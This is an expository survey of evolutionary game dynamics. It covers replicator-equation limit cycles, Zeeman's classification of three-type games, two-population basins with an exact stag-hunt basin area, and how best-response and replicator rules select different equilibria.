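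Long-run averages do not converge here either, because the stays grow geometrically and the latest one always makes up a large part of the total time. At the end of each stay, the type that has just been common has been common for about 54% of the time so far, the previous type for 30%, and the one before that for 16%. The same percentages recur after the next stay, shifted by one type, so the averages keep moving around a triangle inside the simplex. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe the same triangle, whose corners are the states where two of the three payoffs are zero.

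### Lotka–Volterra equations

A game with n types has the same trajectories as a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species. The reason is the rule that the log of the ratio of two shares changes at the rate of their payoff difference. Let yᵢ = xᵢ/xₙ be the number of individuals of type i for each individual of type n. Then

d/dt log yᵢ = (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ₙ = xₙ[rᵢ + cᵢ₁y₁ + … + cᵢ,ₙ₋₁yₙ₋₁],

with rᵢ = aᵢₙ − aₙₙ and cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aₙⱼ. The factor xₙ affects only the speed. What remains is a Lotka–Volterra system in which species i has the intrinsic growth rate rᵢ and species j changes its growth by cᵢⱼ per individual. The intrinsic rates may differ, unlike in the derivation of the replicator equation from growth, because one type now serves as the unit of measurement and is no longer a species.

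Results can pass in both directions. The original predator–prey model, in which both numbers oscillate forever, corresponds to a three-type game with closed orbits.

### Why three types have no limit cycle

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, usually one that nearby trajectories approach. The closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors with D = 0 are not limit cycles, because each has other closed orbits arbitrarily close to it.

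Hofbauer showed in 1981 that three-type games have no limit cycles, using the equivalence with two-species Lotka–Volterra systems. Let u and v be the numbers of the two species. Multiplying both growth equations by a function of the form uᵖ⁻¹vᵠ⁻¹ changes only the speed. If there is a single interior rest point, one can choose p and q so that the rate at which the new motion expands small areas is

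K uᵖ⁻¹vᵠ⁻¹

for some constant K. If K is not zero, all areas expand or all shrink. A closed trajectory is then impossible, because the motion carries the region inside it onto itself and so would have to preserve its area. If K is zero, the motion preserves area everywhere, and any closed trajectories form continuous families. (A closed trajectory has to surround a rest point. If the game has a whole line of interior rest points, the trajectory would have to cross that line, which is impossible.)

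This contradicts a claim by Taylor and Jonker about their game with the parameter α, the one with a stable state that is not an ESS. They wrote that at α = 3 the linear terms do not determine whether the interior rest point is stable, but higher-order terms show that it is. From this they inferred that a stable limit cycle surrounds the rest point when α is slightly larger.

Zeeman found the mistake. After one subtracts the diagonal entries, the game is rock-paper-scissors for α between 1 and 4, with gains 3, 4 − α and 2 and losses 1, α − 1 and 3. Therefore

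D = 6(4 − α) − 3(α − 1) = 9(3 − α).

At α = 3 all the interior trajectories except the rest point are closed, and Zeeman's Lyapunov function becomes a conserved quantity. In this game one can write it as

x₁³x₂²x₃⁶/(3x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₃)¹¹,

which stays constant along every trajectory.

Taylor and Jonker's inference of a cycle fails because trajectories are not pulled towards the rest point at α = 3. If they were, then after a small increase in α those at some distance from the rest point would still move inwards, while those very close to it would start to move outwards, and a cycle would have to lie between them. For α between 3 and 4, every interior trajectory except the rest point instead spirals out to the boundary. Just above 3 the spiral is slow. At α = 3.1, a small disturbance grows by only about 8% per turn, so a few turns on a computer plot could easily look like a cycle.

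### The catalogue of three-type games

Two games have the same phase portrait if a continuous deformation of the simplex carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other and preserves their direction. Zeeman focused on robust portraits, which small changes in the payoffs do not alter. He listed 19, counting a portrait and its time reversal as one. Five of these have an attracting interior rest point, and four have an interior saddle, which attracts trajectories from some directions and repels them in others. The other ten have no interior rest point. Of these ten, four have one attracting state on the boundary, five have two, and one has three. Hofbauer and Sigmund give 33 portraits, counting time reversals separately.

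Zeeman stated this classification as a conjecture, although Sigmund's survey credits him with a proof. Zeeman still had to exclude closed trajectories around the attracting rest point in five of the portraits, and he had a complete proof only for rock-paper-scissors. The theorem on limit cycles rules out these trajectories.

Bomze extended the list to games that are not robust. His 1983 paper had 47 portraits, again up to time reversal. Bomze (1995), in *Lotka-Volterra equation and replicator dynamics*, added two that he had wrongly excluded, in which a line of rest points runs from a vertex to the opposite side. That makes 49, whereas Sigmund's survey gives 102 for the earlier list. According to Schlomiuk and Vulpe (2012), in *Global Topological Classification of Lotka-Volterra Quadratic Differential Systems*, four earlier attempts to classify two-species Lotka–Volterra systems also produced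 conflicting lists.

One of Bomze's examples adds Retaliators to Hawks and Doves. A Retaliator behaves like a Dove until its opponent escalates and then fights back. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, the payoffs are

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff to a Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 |

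Without Hawks, everyone earns 1, so every mixture of Doves and Retaliators is a rest point. Hawks can invade such a mixture only if there are more than twice as many Doves as Retaliators. Depending on the starting state, the population ends up either at a mixture that resists Hawks or at an even split of Hawks and Doves with no Retaliators.

Zeeman also proved that an isolated interior rest point survives any small enough change in the payoffs. As the payoffs change further, it can leave the interior only by reaching the boundary. Two mixed rest points therefore can't merge and vanish the way they do in the three-person public goods game.

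### Limit cycles and chaos with four types

With four types, the argument that failed for Taylor and Jonker works. Zeeman reports an example by Sigmund and his coworkers:

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 | against type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 0 | 1 | ε | 0 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ε |
| Payoff to type 3 | ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff to type 4 | 1 | ε | 0 | 0 |

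The rest point has equal shares, and its eigenvalues are (−1 + ε)/4 and (−ε ± i)/4. At ε = 0 the game is a hypercycle, and two of the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the linearized dynamics neither grow nor decay in the corresponding plane. The rest point still attracts every interior state, because the product of the shares rises except when types 1 and 3 together make up exactly half the population, and no trajectory other than the rest point can stay in such states.

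If ε is slightly negative, the rest point becomes unstable, but trajectories farther out still move inward, and an attracting limit cycle appears around the rest point. Zeeman compares its shape to the seam on a tennis ball. All four types persist on this cycle, and each has an average share of exactly one quarter. As ε decreases further, the cycle expands towards the edges of the tetrahedron.

Four types also allow chaos, in which trajectories stay within a bounded region but never repeat, and tiny differences between starting states grow quickly. Chaos is impossible with three types because the state moves in a plane, where trajectories can't cross. The evidence for chaos with four types is numerical. In 1980, Arneodo and colleagues found strange attractors, the irregular sets that chaotic trajectories approach, in three-species Lotka–Volterra systems, which are equivalent to the replicator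 dynamics of four-type games. Bomze reports that in 1991 Schnabl and colleagues located the simplest strange attractors by searching a two-dimensional slice of the twelve-dimensional space of payoffs.

According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a complete catalogue for four types seems out of reach. There are already 114 possible sign patterns for a matrix with zero diagonal, compared with 10 for three types, if we ignore the labels of the types and the direction of time.

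### Games with a single interior rest point

*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* gives a test, for any number of types, of whether exactly one interior rest point exists. The test uses a matrix whose rows are the differences between consecutive rows of the payoff matrix (each row minus the next), followed by a row of ones. Exactly one interior rest point exists if and only if the cofactors of the entries in this last row are all positive or all negative. (A cofactor is the determinant left after deleting an entry's row and column, with a sign that depends on the entry's position.) Each type's share at the rest point is its cofactor divided by the sum of these cofactors.

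The paper then uses the symmetric matrix B, the one that identifies an interior ESS, to classify the motion:

| Matrix B | Behaviour of interior trajectories |
|---|---|
| Positive definite | All converge to the rest point, which is an ESS |
| Positive semi-definite | The rest point is stable |
| Zero | The product of the shares, each raised to its share at the rest point, is constant |
| Negative definite | All except the rest point approach the boundary |
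| Indefinite | B does not determine the outcome |

For rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and equal losses, B is always definite or zero, so the test gives a complete answer. For other games it does not always give one, because B depends only on the sums aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ and leaves out the part of the game that makes populations rotate. In Taylor and Jonker's game, B is indefinite for every positive α, but the trajectories change from inward to outward spirals at α = 3. Zeeman's game with two basins also has an indefinite B. The paper describes B as negative semi-definite in a further example, an interior saddle, but the eigenvalues of that B are 6 and −6, so it is also indefinite.

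### How many stable states random games have

In *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity*, Nassor, Biermé and colleagues (2026) counted the stable states of random games with ten types. They set the diagonal entries of each payoff matrix to zero and drew the others independently from a standard normal distribution. For each of 10,000 games, they checked all 1,023 sets of types for a rest point and tested each rest point they found for stability.

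The games usually had between one and seven Nash equilibria. Most had either one or two asymptotically stable states, about equally often, but some had none. The stable states typically contained only a few of the ten types, fewer than the Nash equilibria did.

Stable vertices were very rare because the diagonal was set to zero. A vertex is then stable only if all nine other entries in its column are negative, which has probability 1/512, so on average there is one stable vertex in about 51 games. Setting the diagonal to zero does not exclude any game, but it changes how often each kind occurs and makes stable takeover much rarer. If the diagonal entries came from the same distribution as the others, each would be the largest in its column with probability 1/10, and a game would have one stable vertex on average.

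Nassor and colleagues also studied payoffs from a model of competing disease strains, in which μ is the ratio of single to double infections. At small μ, most games have several stable states, each with about two types. At large μ, most have none. The game is then nearly zero-sum, like rock-paper-scissors with b = a, where nothing pulls the population towards the rest point. At every μ, about 70% of the Nash equilibria are not asymptotically stable. The proportion of stable states that are not ESSs rises from a small fraction at small μ to more than 80% at large μ.

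Nassor and colleagues suggest that games without a stable state have limit cycles or chaos. But they enumerated rest points and did not follow trajectories, so some of these populations could instead approach the boundary, spending longer and longer near each of several states in turn.

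## Two populations: basins computed exactly

So far, individuals have met others from their own population. In many conflicts, the two sides belong to separate groups, such as males and females, and each group evolves only in response to the other. With two types in each group, the state is a point in a square. One can then derive the exact boundary between two basins and, in some games, their exact areas.

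### The two-population equation

Let x be the list of shares in population 1 and y the list in population 2. When type i of population 1 meets type j of population 2, the first earns aᵢⱼ and the second bⱼᵢ. The two-population replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx].

As before, the last term in each line is the population's average payoff.

A type's payoff no longer depends on the shares in its own population. As a result, no interior rest point can be asymptotically stable. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, gives a short proof. Measure each type against the first one in its population, with zᵢ = log(xᵢ/x₁) and wⱼ = log(yⱼ/y₁). The rule for the log of a ratio gives

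dzᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁,

which depends only on the w's. In the same way, dwⱼ/dt depends only on the z's. The rate at which a flow expands small volumes is the sum of the derivatives of each coordinate's speed with respect to that coordinate, and here every term of this sum is zero. A cloud of starting states therefore changes its shape but keeps its volume in these coordinates. Around an asymptotically stable rest point, a small cloud would have to contract towards a single point, and its volume would shrink to zero.

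The argument also applies to any face on which both populations are mixed. If only one population is mixed, its types all get the same payoff against the single opposing type, so its shares stay where a disturbance leaves them. An asymptotically stable state must therefore have one type in each population. It must also be a strict Nash equilibrium, since a type that did equally well could enter and would not die out.

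### Hawks on one side, Doves on the other

The hawk-dove game changes character when the opponents come from a second population. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 8, let u and v be the shares of Hawks in the two populations. Then

du/dt = u(1 − u)(1 − 4v),

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(1 − 4u).

The mixed state, with one quarter Hawks in each population, is still a rest point. A disturbance that moves both shares by the same amount shrinks at the rate 0.75, as it does in a single population. But a disturbance that raises one share and lowers the other grows at the rate 0.75, doubling every 0.92 units of time, so the mixed state is a saddle. The disturbance grows because extra Hawks in population 1 favor Doves in population 2, and the loss of Hawks there favors Hawks in population 1.

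The log-ratio rule also shows where the populations end up:

d/dt {log[u/(1 − u)] − log[v/(1 − v)]} = 4(u − v).

The population that starts with the larger share of Hawks keeps extending its lead on this scale. The two Hawk shares cannot both tend to 0, because Hawks spread when they are rare in both populations, and they cannot both tend to 1, because Doves spread when they are rare in both. So the population that starts with the larger share of Hawks becomes all Hawks, and the other becomes all Doves. The separatrix is the diagonal u = v, and each basin is half the square.

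Nobody fights in the final state. The Hawks earn 2 and the Doves nothing, so the average payoff is 1, compared with 0.75 in the mixed state. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the same outcome for owners and intruders, where either all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove (the bourgeois convention), or the reverse. As in the one-population game with four strategies, the role that escalates more often at the start ends up with the prize. Experimenters have looked for this specialisation in the laboratory.

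### A conserved quantity

For a general game with two types on each side, let u and v be the shares of type 1. If neither population's payoff advantage is constant, the equation takes the form

du/dt = α u(1 − u)(v − q),

dv/dt = β v(1 − v)(u − p),

where α = a₁₁ − a₂₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂, q = (a₂₂ − a₁₂)/α, and β and p come from population 2's payoffs in the same way. When p and q lie between 0 and 1, there is a mixed rest point at u = p and v = q. The rest value p of population 1's share depends only on the payoffs of population 2, because it is the share that makes population 2's types do equally well.

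Let Dₚ(u) be the relative entropy of the share u from its rest value:

Dₚ(u) = p log(p/u) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − u)].

Its derivative with respect to u is (u − p)/[u(1 − u)], so along a trajectory Dₚ(u) changes at the rate α(u − p)(v − q). The corresponding quantity D_q(v) changes at the rate β(u − p)(v − q). The combination

β Dₚ(u) − α D_q(v)

is therefore constant along every trajectory.

If α and β have opposite signs, the conserved quantity is, up to sign, a weighted sum of two distances, and the trajectories are closed curves around the rest point. Hofbauer's example is Richard Dawkins's battle of the sexes, where males are faithful or philandering and females are fast or coy. Coy females insist on a long courtship. Philanderers do well among fast females, coy females among philanderers, faithful males among coy females, and fast females among faithful males, so the shares cycle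 forever. Hofbauer advises against standard numerical solvers for these equations because they do not keep the conserved quantity constant.

If α and β have the same sign, the constant is a difference of two distances and the rest point is a saddle. In hawk-dove, α and β are both negative, and in a coordination game they are both positive. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) describes the same division in terms of payoffs, with every two-by-two game being a rescaled version of either a zero-sum game or a partnership game.

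With three or more types on each side, only special classes of games are known to have such a conserved quantity. Hofbauer shows that with three types, a rest point whose eigenvalues are all imaginary is typically unstable, although the population can take a very long time to move away from it. In larger games, researchers can usually certify only part of a basin.

### The stag hunt

Suppose that two stag hunters earn 3 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 2. In one population, stag hunting takes over from any share above 2/3, so hare's basin is 2/3 of the segment. In two populations with stag shares u and v,

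du/dt = u(1 − u)(3v − 2),

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(3u − 2).

Here α = β = 3 and p = q = 2/3. After we remove constants, the conserved quantity becomes the ratio

u²(1 − u) / [v²(1 − v)].

A trajectory on the separatrix converges to the mixed state, where the ratio is 1, so it has to satisfy u²(1 − u) = v²(1 − v). Moving everything to one side and factorising gives

(u − v)(u + v − u² − uv − v²) = 0.

One solution is the diagonal, along which populations leave the mixed state for one of the two corners. The other is the separatrix:

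u² + uv + v² = u + v.

This is an arc of an ellipse from (0, 1) through (2/3, 2/3) to (1, 0). To the left of the mixed rest point, u is below 2/3 and v is above it, so u rises and v falls, and the population moves along the arc towards the rest point. The population also moves towards the rest point from the right.

Hare's basin is the region below the arc. Solving for v gives

v = ½[1 − u + √(1 + 2u − 3u²)],

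and the area is the integral of this expression from 0 to 1. The part ½(1 − u) contributes 1/4. For the rest, complete the square:

1 + 2u − 3u² = 3[4/9 − (u − 1/3)²].

The root is √3 times the height of a semicircle with radius 2/3 and centre u = 1/3. The area under this semicircle between u = 0 and u = 1 is 4π/27 + √3/18, and multiplying by √3/2 gives 2√3π/27 + 1/12. Hare's basin therefore has the area

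1/4 + 1/12 + 2√3π/27 = (9 + 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.736,

which leaves 0.264 for stag.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, obtained this number for a stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 2. A lone deviator loses 1 among stag hunters and 2 among hare hunters in both games, so the trajectories are identical. (One sentence of theirs puts the share of hare at 2/3 in the mixed state, but their proof correctly uses 2/3 for stag.)

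Hare's basin is larger than in one population because the separatrix curves outwards. The region below the straight lines joining (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the mixed state has an area of exactly 2/3, which is the size of hare's basin in one population. With two populations, the basin also includes the two slivers between these lines and the separatrix. The separatrix stays below its tangent u + v = 4/3, so the basin's area is at most 7/9.

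When the integral for a basin's area has no simple formula, polygons can still bound the area. Panageas and Piliouras use them for games in which a deviator loses w times as much at one equilibrium as at the other, where the separatrix satisfies uʷ(1 − u) = vʷ(1 − v).

### Three ways to choose an equilibrium

Both corners of the stag hunt are strict equilibria, so static stability does not favour either. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, make the general point that such concepts show only that a state resists invasion, and not that a population is likely to reach it. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, compare three criteria that do choose between the two equilibria:

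- Risk dominance: multiply the losses that a lone deviator from each population would suffer. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.
- Basin: choose the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction.
- Centre: choose the equilibrium that the populations reach if both types are equally common on each side at the start.

In a symmetric game within one population, all three agree. With two populations, type 1 is risk-dominant when (1 − p)(1 − q) > pq, which simplifies to p + q < 1. This condition does not involve α or β, but the motion depends on their ratio c = β/α, which compares the payoff scales of the two populations.

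The criteria agree if c = 1, apart from ties. They also agree if p and q are both below one half, because type 1 then grows in both populations from the centre. If both are above one half, type 2 wins by all three criteria. Otherwise the answer may depend on c. Zhang and Hofbauer prove that an equilibrium that is risk-dominant and wins from the centre also has the larger basin, so the equilibrium with the larger basin always satisfies at least one of the other two criteria.

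*Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection* (Zhang, 2012) gives an example with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6. The following payoffs produce these values, and players who fail to coordinate get zero.

| | Both play type 1 | Both play type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in population 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Payoff in population 2, c = 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Payoff in population 2, c = 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The last row uses the payoffs from the middle row, with population 2's divided by five. The division doesn't change population 2's preferences, so the two games are equivalent in classical game theory, and type 1 is risk-dominant in both. But in the replicator equation, payoffs are growth rates, so population 2 adapts five times more slowly in the last row.

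| | Risk-dominant | Reached from the centre | Larger basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | Type 1 | Type 1 | Type 1, with 53.9% |
| c = 0.1 | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 2, with 53.2% |

At the centre, half of population 2 plays type 1. Type 1 does better than type 2 in population 1 only if that share is above 60%, so population 1 starts to move towards type 2, while population 2 starts to move towards type 1. If population 2 changes slowly enough, population 1 moves so far that type 2 becomes the better type in population 2 as well, and population 2 turns towards type 2.

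The conserved quantity gives the exact point at which the winner from the centre changes. The centre lies on the separatrix when c Dₚ(½) = D_q(½), so

c = 0.0201/0.0823 ≈ 0.245.

Numerical integration shows that the type with the larger basin changes at a slightly lower value, about 0.23. Between these two values, type 2 wins from the centre although type 1 is risk-dominant and has the larger basin. Zhang finds numerically that the type that wins from the centre rarely has the smaller basin, so when the risk-dominant type loses from the centre, the winner usually has the larger basin.

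As c tends to 0, population 2 hardly changes while population 1 converges to one type, so only the initial v matters. The area of type 2's basin then approaches q, or 60% of the square. As c tends to infinity, it approaches p, or 30%. Predicting the outcome from basin sizes therefore requires knowing how fast the two populations adapt relative to each other, as well as the payoffs in each.

In *Equilibrium Selection*, Hofbauer considers populations that migrate at random along a line, with a different equilibrium established at each end. Type 1 drives out type 2 if p and q are both below one half, or if c = 1 and p + q < 1. In the remaining cases, the winner can again depend on the payoff scales.

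### Average efficiency

Computer scientists measure how much selfish behaviour reduces total payoff by the price of anarchy, which is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras replace the worst equilibrium's payoff with the average across equilibria, weighted by basin size, and call the resulting ratio the average price of anarchy. A value of 1 means that almost every starting state leads to an optimal outcome.

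The definition requires each trajectory to converge to a single rest point. Panageas and Piliouras prove this for networks of partnership games and for congestion games with linear costs, even where the rest points form a continuum. They also prove that the set of starting states that converge to unstable rest points has zero volume, so the mixed state of a coordination game has no weight. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) extends the convergence result to a family of dynamics that includes gradient descent.

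Take a game in which both players earn 1 if they agree on the first option, w if they agree on the second, and nothing otherwise. The price of anarchy grows without limit as w increases, but the average price of anarchy is never more than about 1.21. A large w makes the worse equilibrium costly and also shrinks its basin. For w = 2 the basins are those of the stag hunt, and the ratio is

2/(0.736 × 2 + 0.264 × 1) ≈ 1.15.

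This figure does not apply to the stag hunt itself, because games with the same two basins can have quite different ratios:

| Game | Payoff at the stag and hare equilibria | Average payoff | Average price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement game with w = 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| Stag hunt with payoffs 3, 0, 2, 2 | 3 and 2 | 2.26 | 1.33 |
| Stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 4, 2 | 5 and 2 | 2.79 | 1.79 |

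In the agreement game, the equilibrium with the larger basin also has the higher payoff, but in a stag hunt where hare is risk-dominant, it has the lower payoff. The ratio has no upper limit across such stag hunts, because stag's basin can be made arbitrarily small and its payoff arbitrarily large. The bound of 1.21 therefore depends on a class of games in which risk dominance and payoff dominance always coincide.

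Panageas and Piliouras also study a star network, in which one central player plays the agreement game with each of the others. The average price of anarchy is at most 1.42 for any number of players. In load balancing, players choose machines and the cost is the load on the busiest one. The average price of anarchy there is at most 1.5, and exactly 1 except for special cost functions.

The size of a basin also depends on whether time is continuous. *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity* (2014) considers the agreement game with separate generations and finds an average price of anarchy of at most 1.2. In that model the two populations have identical shares after one generation, so the separatrix has a simple equation. For w = 2 it is uv = 4(1 − u)(1 − v), and the better equilibrium's basin has an area of 0.717, compared with 0.736 in continuous time.

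### What uniform starting states assume

Panageas and Piliouras treat every starting state in the square as equally likely because they want to assume no knowledge of the players' initial beliefs. They note that their method works with any other distribution.

The figure of 0.736 assumes that the two starting shares are independent, as they are under the uniform distribution. Dependence between them can change the probability even if each share on its own remains uniform. If the two populations always start with the same share of stag hunters, they stay on the diagonal, and hare wins with probability 2/3, as in one population. If the shares always add up to 1, hare wins every time, because the whole line u + v = 1 lies below the separatrix.

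The result also depends on how one counts types. Suppose that, in the one-population stag hunt, half of the hare hunters wear hats and the observer lists them as a third type. Behaviour and payoffs stay the same, but under a uniform distribution over the triangle, the probability that the share of stag hunters exceeds 2/3 falls from 1/3 to (1/3)² = 1/9.

The dynamics do not single out a better distribution. The equation preserves a volume, but Hofbauer notes that the total volume of the state space is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution.

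The way the populations form may suggest a distribution of starting shares. If each of many individuals chooses a type by tossing a fair coin, both shares start close to one half, and the centre criterion predicts the outcome better than the basin areas do.

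## Basins with many types and under other rules of adaptation

With three or more types, a basin of attraction rarely has a simple formula. The main exception is a game in which individuals get a payoff only when they meet their own type.

### The matching game

Suppose that two individuals of type i earn aᵢ > 0 each when they meet, and that individuals of different types earn nothing. Type i then expects aᵢxᵢ, and the log-ratio rule gives

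d/dt log(aᵢxᵢ/aⱼxⱼ) = aᵢxᵢ − aⱼxⱼ.

The products therefore keep their order forever, and the type with the largest product takes over, as in the earlier partnership game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1.

The boundaries between the basins are the straight lines on which two products are equal. For payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, they all meet at the interior rest point (6, 3, 2)/11. The basin of type 1 is a quadrilateral whose corners are vertex 1, this rest point, and the thresholds (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (3/4, 0, 1/4) on the two adjacent sides. A line from vertex 1 to the rest point cuts it into two triangles. If a triangle has one corner at vertex 1 and the others at y and z, its area as a fraction of the simplex is |y₂z₃ − y₃z₂|, so the basin's area is

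1/3 × 2/11 + 3/11 × 1/4 = 17/132 ≈ 12.9%.

The same calculation gives 56/165, or 33.9%, for type 2 and 117/220, or 53.2%, for type 3. For any number of types, a volume formula in Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, gives the basin of type i as

Σ (−1)^|T| / (1 + Σ aᵢ/aₖ),

where the outer sum runs over all sets T of other types, including the empty set, and the inner sum runs over the types k in T.

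This works because a third type never affects the comparison between two others. In most games it does, and the boundaries are then usually curved.

### Switching to the best strategy

The basins also depend on how individuals adapt. Under best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population switches at each moment to whichever strategy currently earns the most. If b is the vertex of that strategy, then

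dx/dt = b − x.

While the best strategy b stays the same, the population moves in a straight line towards it, and the population changes direction when another strategy becomes the best. All the other types shrink at the same relative rate, even if one earns almost as much as the best and another earns far less. Under the replicator equation, the second-best type can grow too.

With two types, both rules always move the population in the same direction, so the basins are identical. They are also identical in the matching game, because moving towards the type with the largest product keeps that product the largest.

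Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare the two rules in a game that Haruvy and Stahl had used in experiments:

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Payoff to type 2 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

Types 2 and 3 are strict equilibria. Under best response, type 2 takes over only if it earns the most at the start. It earns more than type 1 when x₂ > 3x₁ + x₃, and it then earns more than type 3 as well. The states that satisfy this inequality form a triangle with corners at vertex 2, (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), which covers exactly 12.5% of the simplex. From almost all other states, type 3 takes over.

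Under the replicator equation, the separatrix is a curve from (0, 1/4, 3/4) to (1/4, 3/4, 0). Numerical integration gives type 2 a basin of about 19.6%, so the rules disagree on about 7% of the simplex. (Golman and Page call the first endpoint a Nash equilibrium, but type 1 would earn 37.5 there, compared with 32.5 for the types present. The second endpoint is the mixed Nash equilibrium.)

In a population where types 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 10%, 55% and 35%, they earn 49.5, 48.5 and 33, for an average of 43.2. Under best response, everyone who switches goes to type 1, including some who leave type 2. Type 3 earns 70 against type 1, so as type 1 spreads, type 3 becomes the best strategy and takes over. Under the replicator equation, types 1 and 2 both earn more than the average, so they grow at the expense of type 3 until type 2 becomes the best strategy and takes over.

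### A game in which the two rules almost never agree

The area of disagreement can cover almost the whole simplex. Golman and Page prove this with the following game, where N is large.

| | against type 1 | against type 2 | against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to type 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Payoff to type 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff to type 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Types 1 and 2 are strict equilibria. Type 3 always earns zero, and type 2 can invade it.

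Suppose N = 5 and all three types are equally common. Type 1 earns −1.4, type 2 earns −39.7, and type 3 earns 0. Type 3 is the best strategy, so under best response the population moves towards vertex 3. Types 1 and 2 shrink in the same proportion, and type 1 still earns less than zero. Type 2 does badly only because of its encounters with type 1, so once the share of type 1 falls to 2/N³, or 1.6%, type 2 becomes the best strategy and takes over.

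Under the replicator equation, a type's share grows when its payoff is above the population average, which is −13.7 at the start. Type 1's payoff is negative but far above this average, so its share grows along with type 3's, while type 2 collapses. Without type 2, type 1 has a higher payoff than type 3 unless type 1 is very rare, and it takes over.

For N > 2, type 1 takes over under the replicator equation whenever its share exceeds 1/N. Under best response, type 2 takes over whenever the shares of types 1 and 2 both exceed 1/N. The two rules therefore lead to different equilibria from at least a fraction (1 − 2/N)² of the starting points in the simplex, which is 96% for N = 100.

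Neither rule is better in general at finding the equilibrium with the higher payoff. In this game best response finds it, since two individuals of type 2 earn 2 each and two of type 1 earn only 1. Golman and Page also give a four-type stag hunt in which the replicator equation does better. It adds predators, and prey that only the predators can exploit, to the hare and stag hunters:

| | against hare | against stag | against predator | against prey |
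|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff to stag | 1 | N + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff to predator | 0 | 0 | 0 | N² |
| Payoff to prey | 0 | 0 | −N² | 0 |

Under best response, almost everyone first becomes a predator. By the time prey are no longer common enough to be worth hunting, stag hunters are too rare to find one another, and hare hunting takes over. Under the replicator equation, the predators' gains and the prey's losses cancel in the average payoff. The share of stag hunters grows whenever it is above 1/N, so for large N they take over from almost every starting state.

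In both games, the best strategy at first is one that cannot survive on its own. A lemma in the 2009 paper *Evolutionary Dynamics May Eliminate All Strategies Used in Correlated Equilibria* helps to explain what happens next under best response. When the population switches from one best strategy to another, the new one earns more against the old one than the old one earns against itself. In the three-type game, only type 2 earns more than zero against type 3, so only type 2 can follow it. No strategy can follow a strict equilibrium, so the population never switches away from it.

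### What disagreement requires

Golman and Page also derive a condition that any such family of games must satisfy. Suppose the overlap between the two rules' basins shrinks to zero as N grows, and some vertex is an ESS whose type earns more than the average throughout a neighbourhood that is the same for every large N. Then the fraction of the simplex in which that type is the best strategy must also shrink to zero.

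To see why, suppose they do not. Payoffs are linear, so these states form a convex set that includes the vertex. A non-vanishing part of this set must then lie inside the fixed region around the vertex. From there the population converges to the vertex under best response, because the type is and remains the best strategy, and under the replicator equation, because the type's share keeps rising. The overlap therefore cannot vanish.

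In the three-type game, the condition applies to type 1 but not to type 2. Type 1 is the best strategy only if type 2 is very rare. The neighbourhood of type 2 shrinks because type 2 earns less than type 3 even when the share of type 1 is only 2/N³.

*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro 2016) gives conditions under which the replicator and best-response rules agree. One of them uses indifference lines, on which two types i and j earn the same. If i and j also earn the same as each other against every third type, a population on their line stays on it under the replicator equation, because the ratio of their shares does not change. Such a line can separate the basins under both rules. If it divides the simplex into two parts, and the population cannot leave either part under either rule, a stable vertex i on one side has the same basin under both. In the matching game, every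 indifference line has this property.

A weaker condition guarantees that the stable vertex's basins under the two rules overlap. It requires an unstable interior Nash equilibrium and a sector around the vertex, bounded by indifference lines, that no replicator trajectory leaves. The whole sector then lies in the vertex's basin under both rules.

An interior equilibrium is not enough by itself to make the basins under the replicator equation and best response overlap. Castro varies Zeeman's game with two attracting states, type 1's vertex and an even split of all three types. As the payoffs change, the vertex's basin shrinks to nothing under the replicator equation but remains large under best response. The condition for overlap does not hold because the even split is stable.

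Even when the two rules agree, a population may not reach a Nash equilibrium. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) presents games with a single Nash equilibrium where, from almost all starting states, both rules eliminate every strategy used in that equilibrium.

### Mixing two rules

Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, shows that when two rules of adaptation lead to different equilibria, a population that uses both can end up at a third equilibrium.

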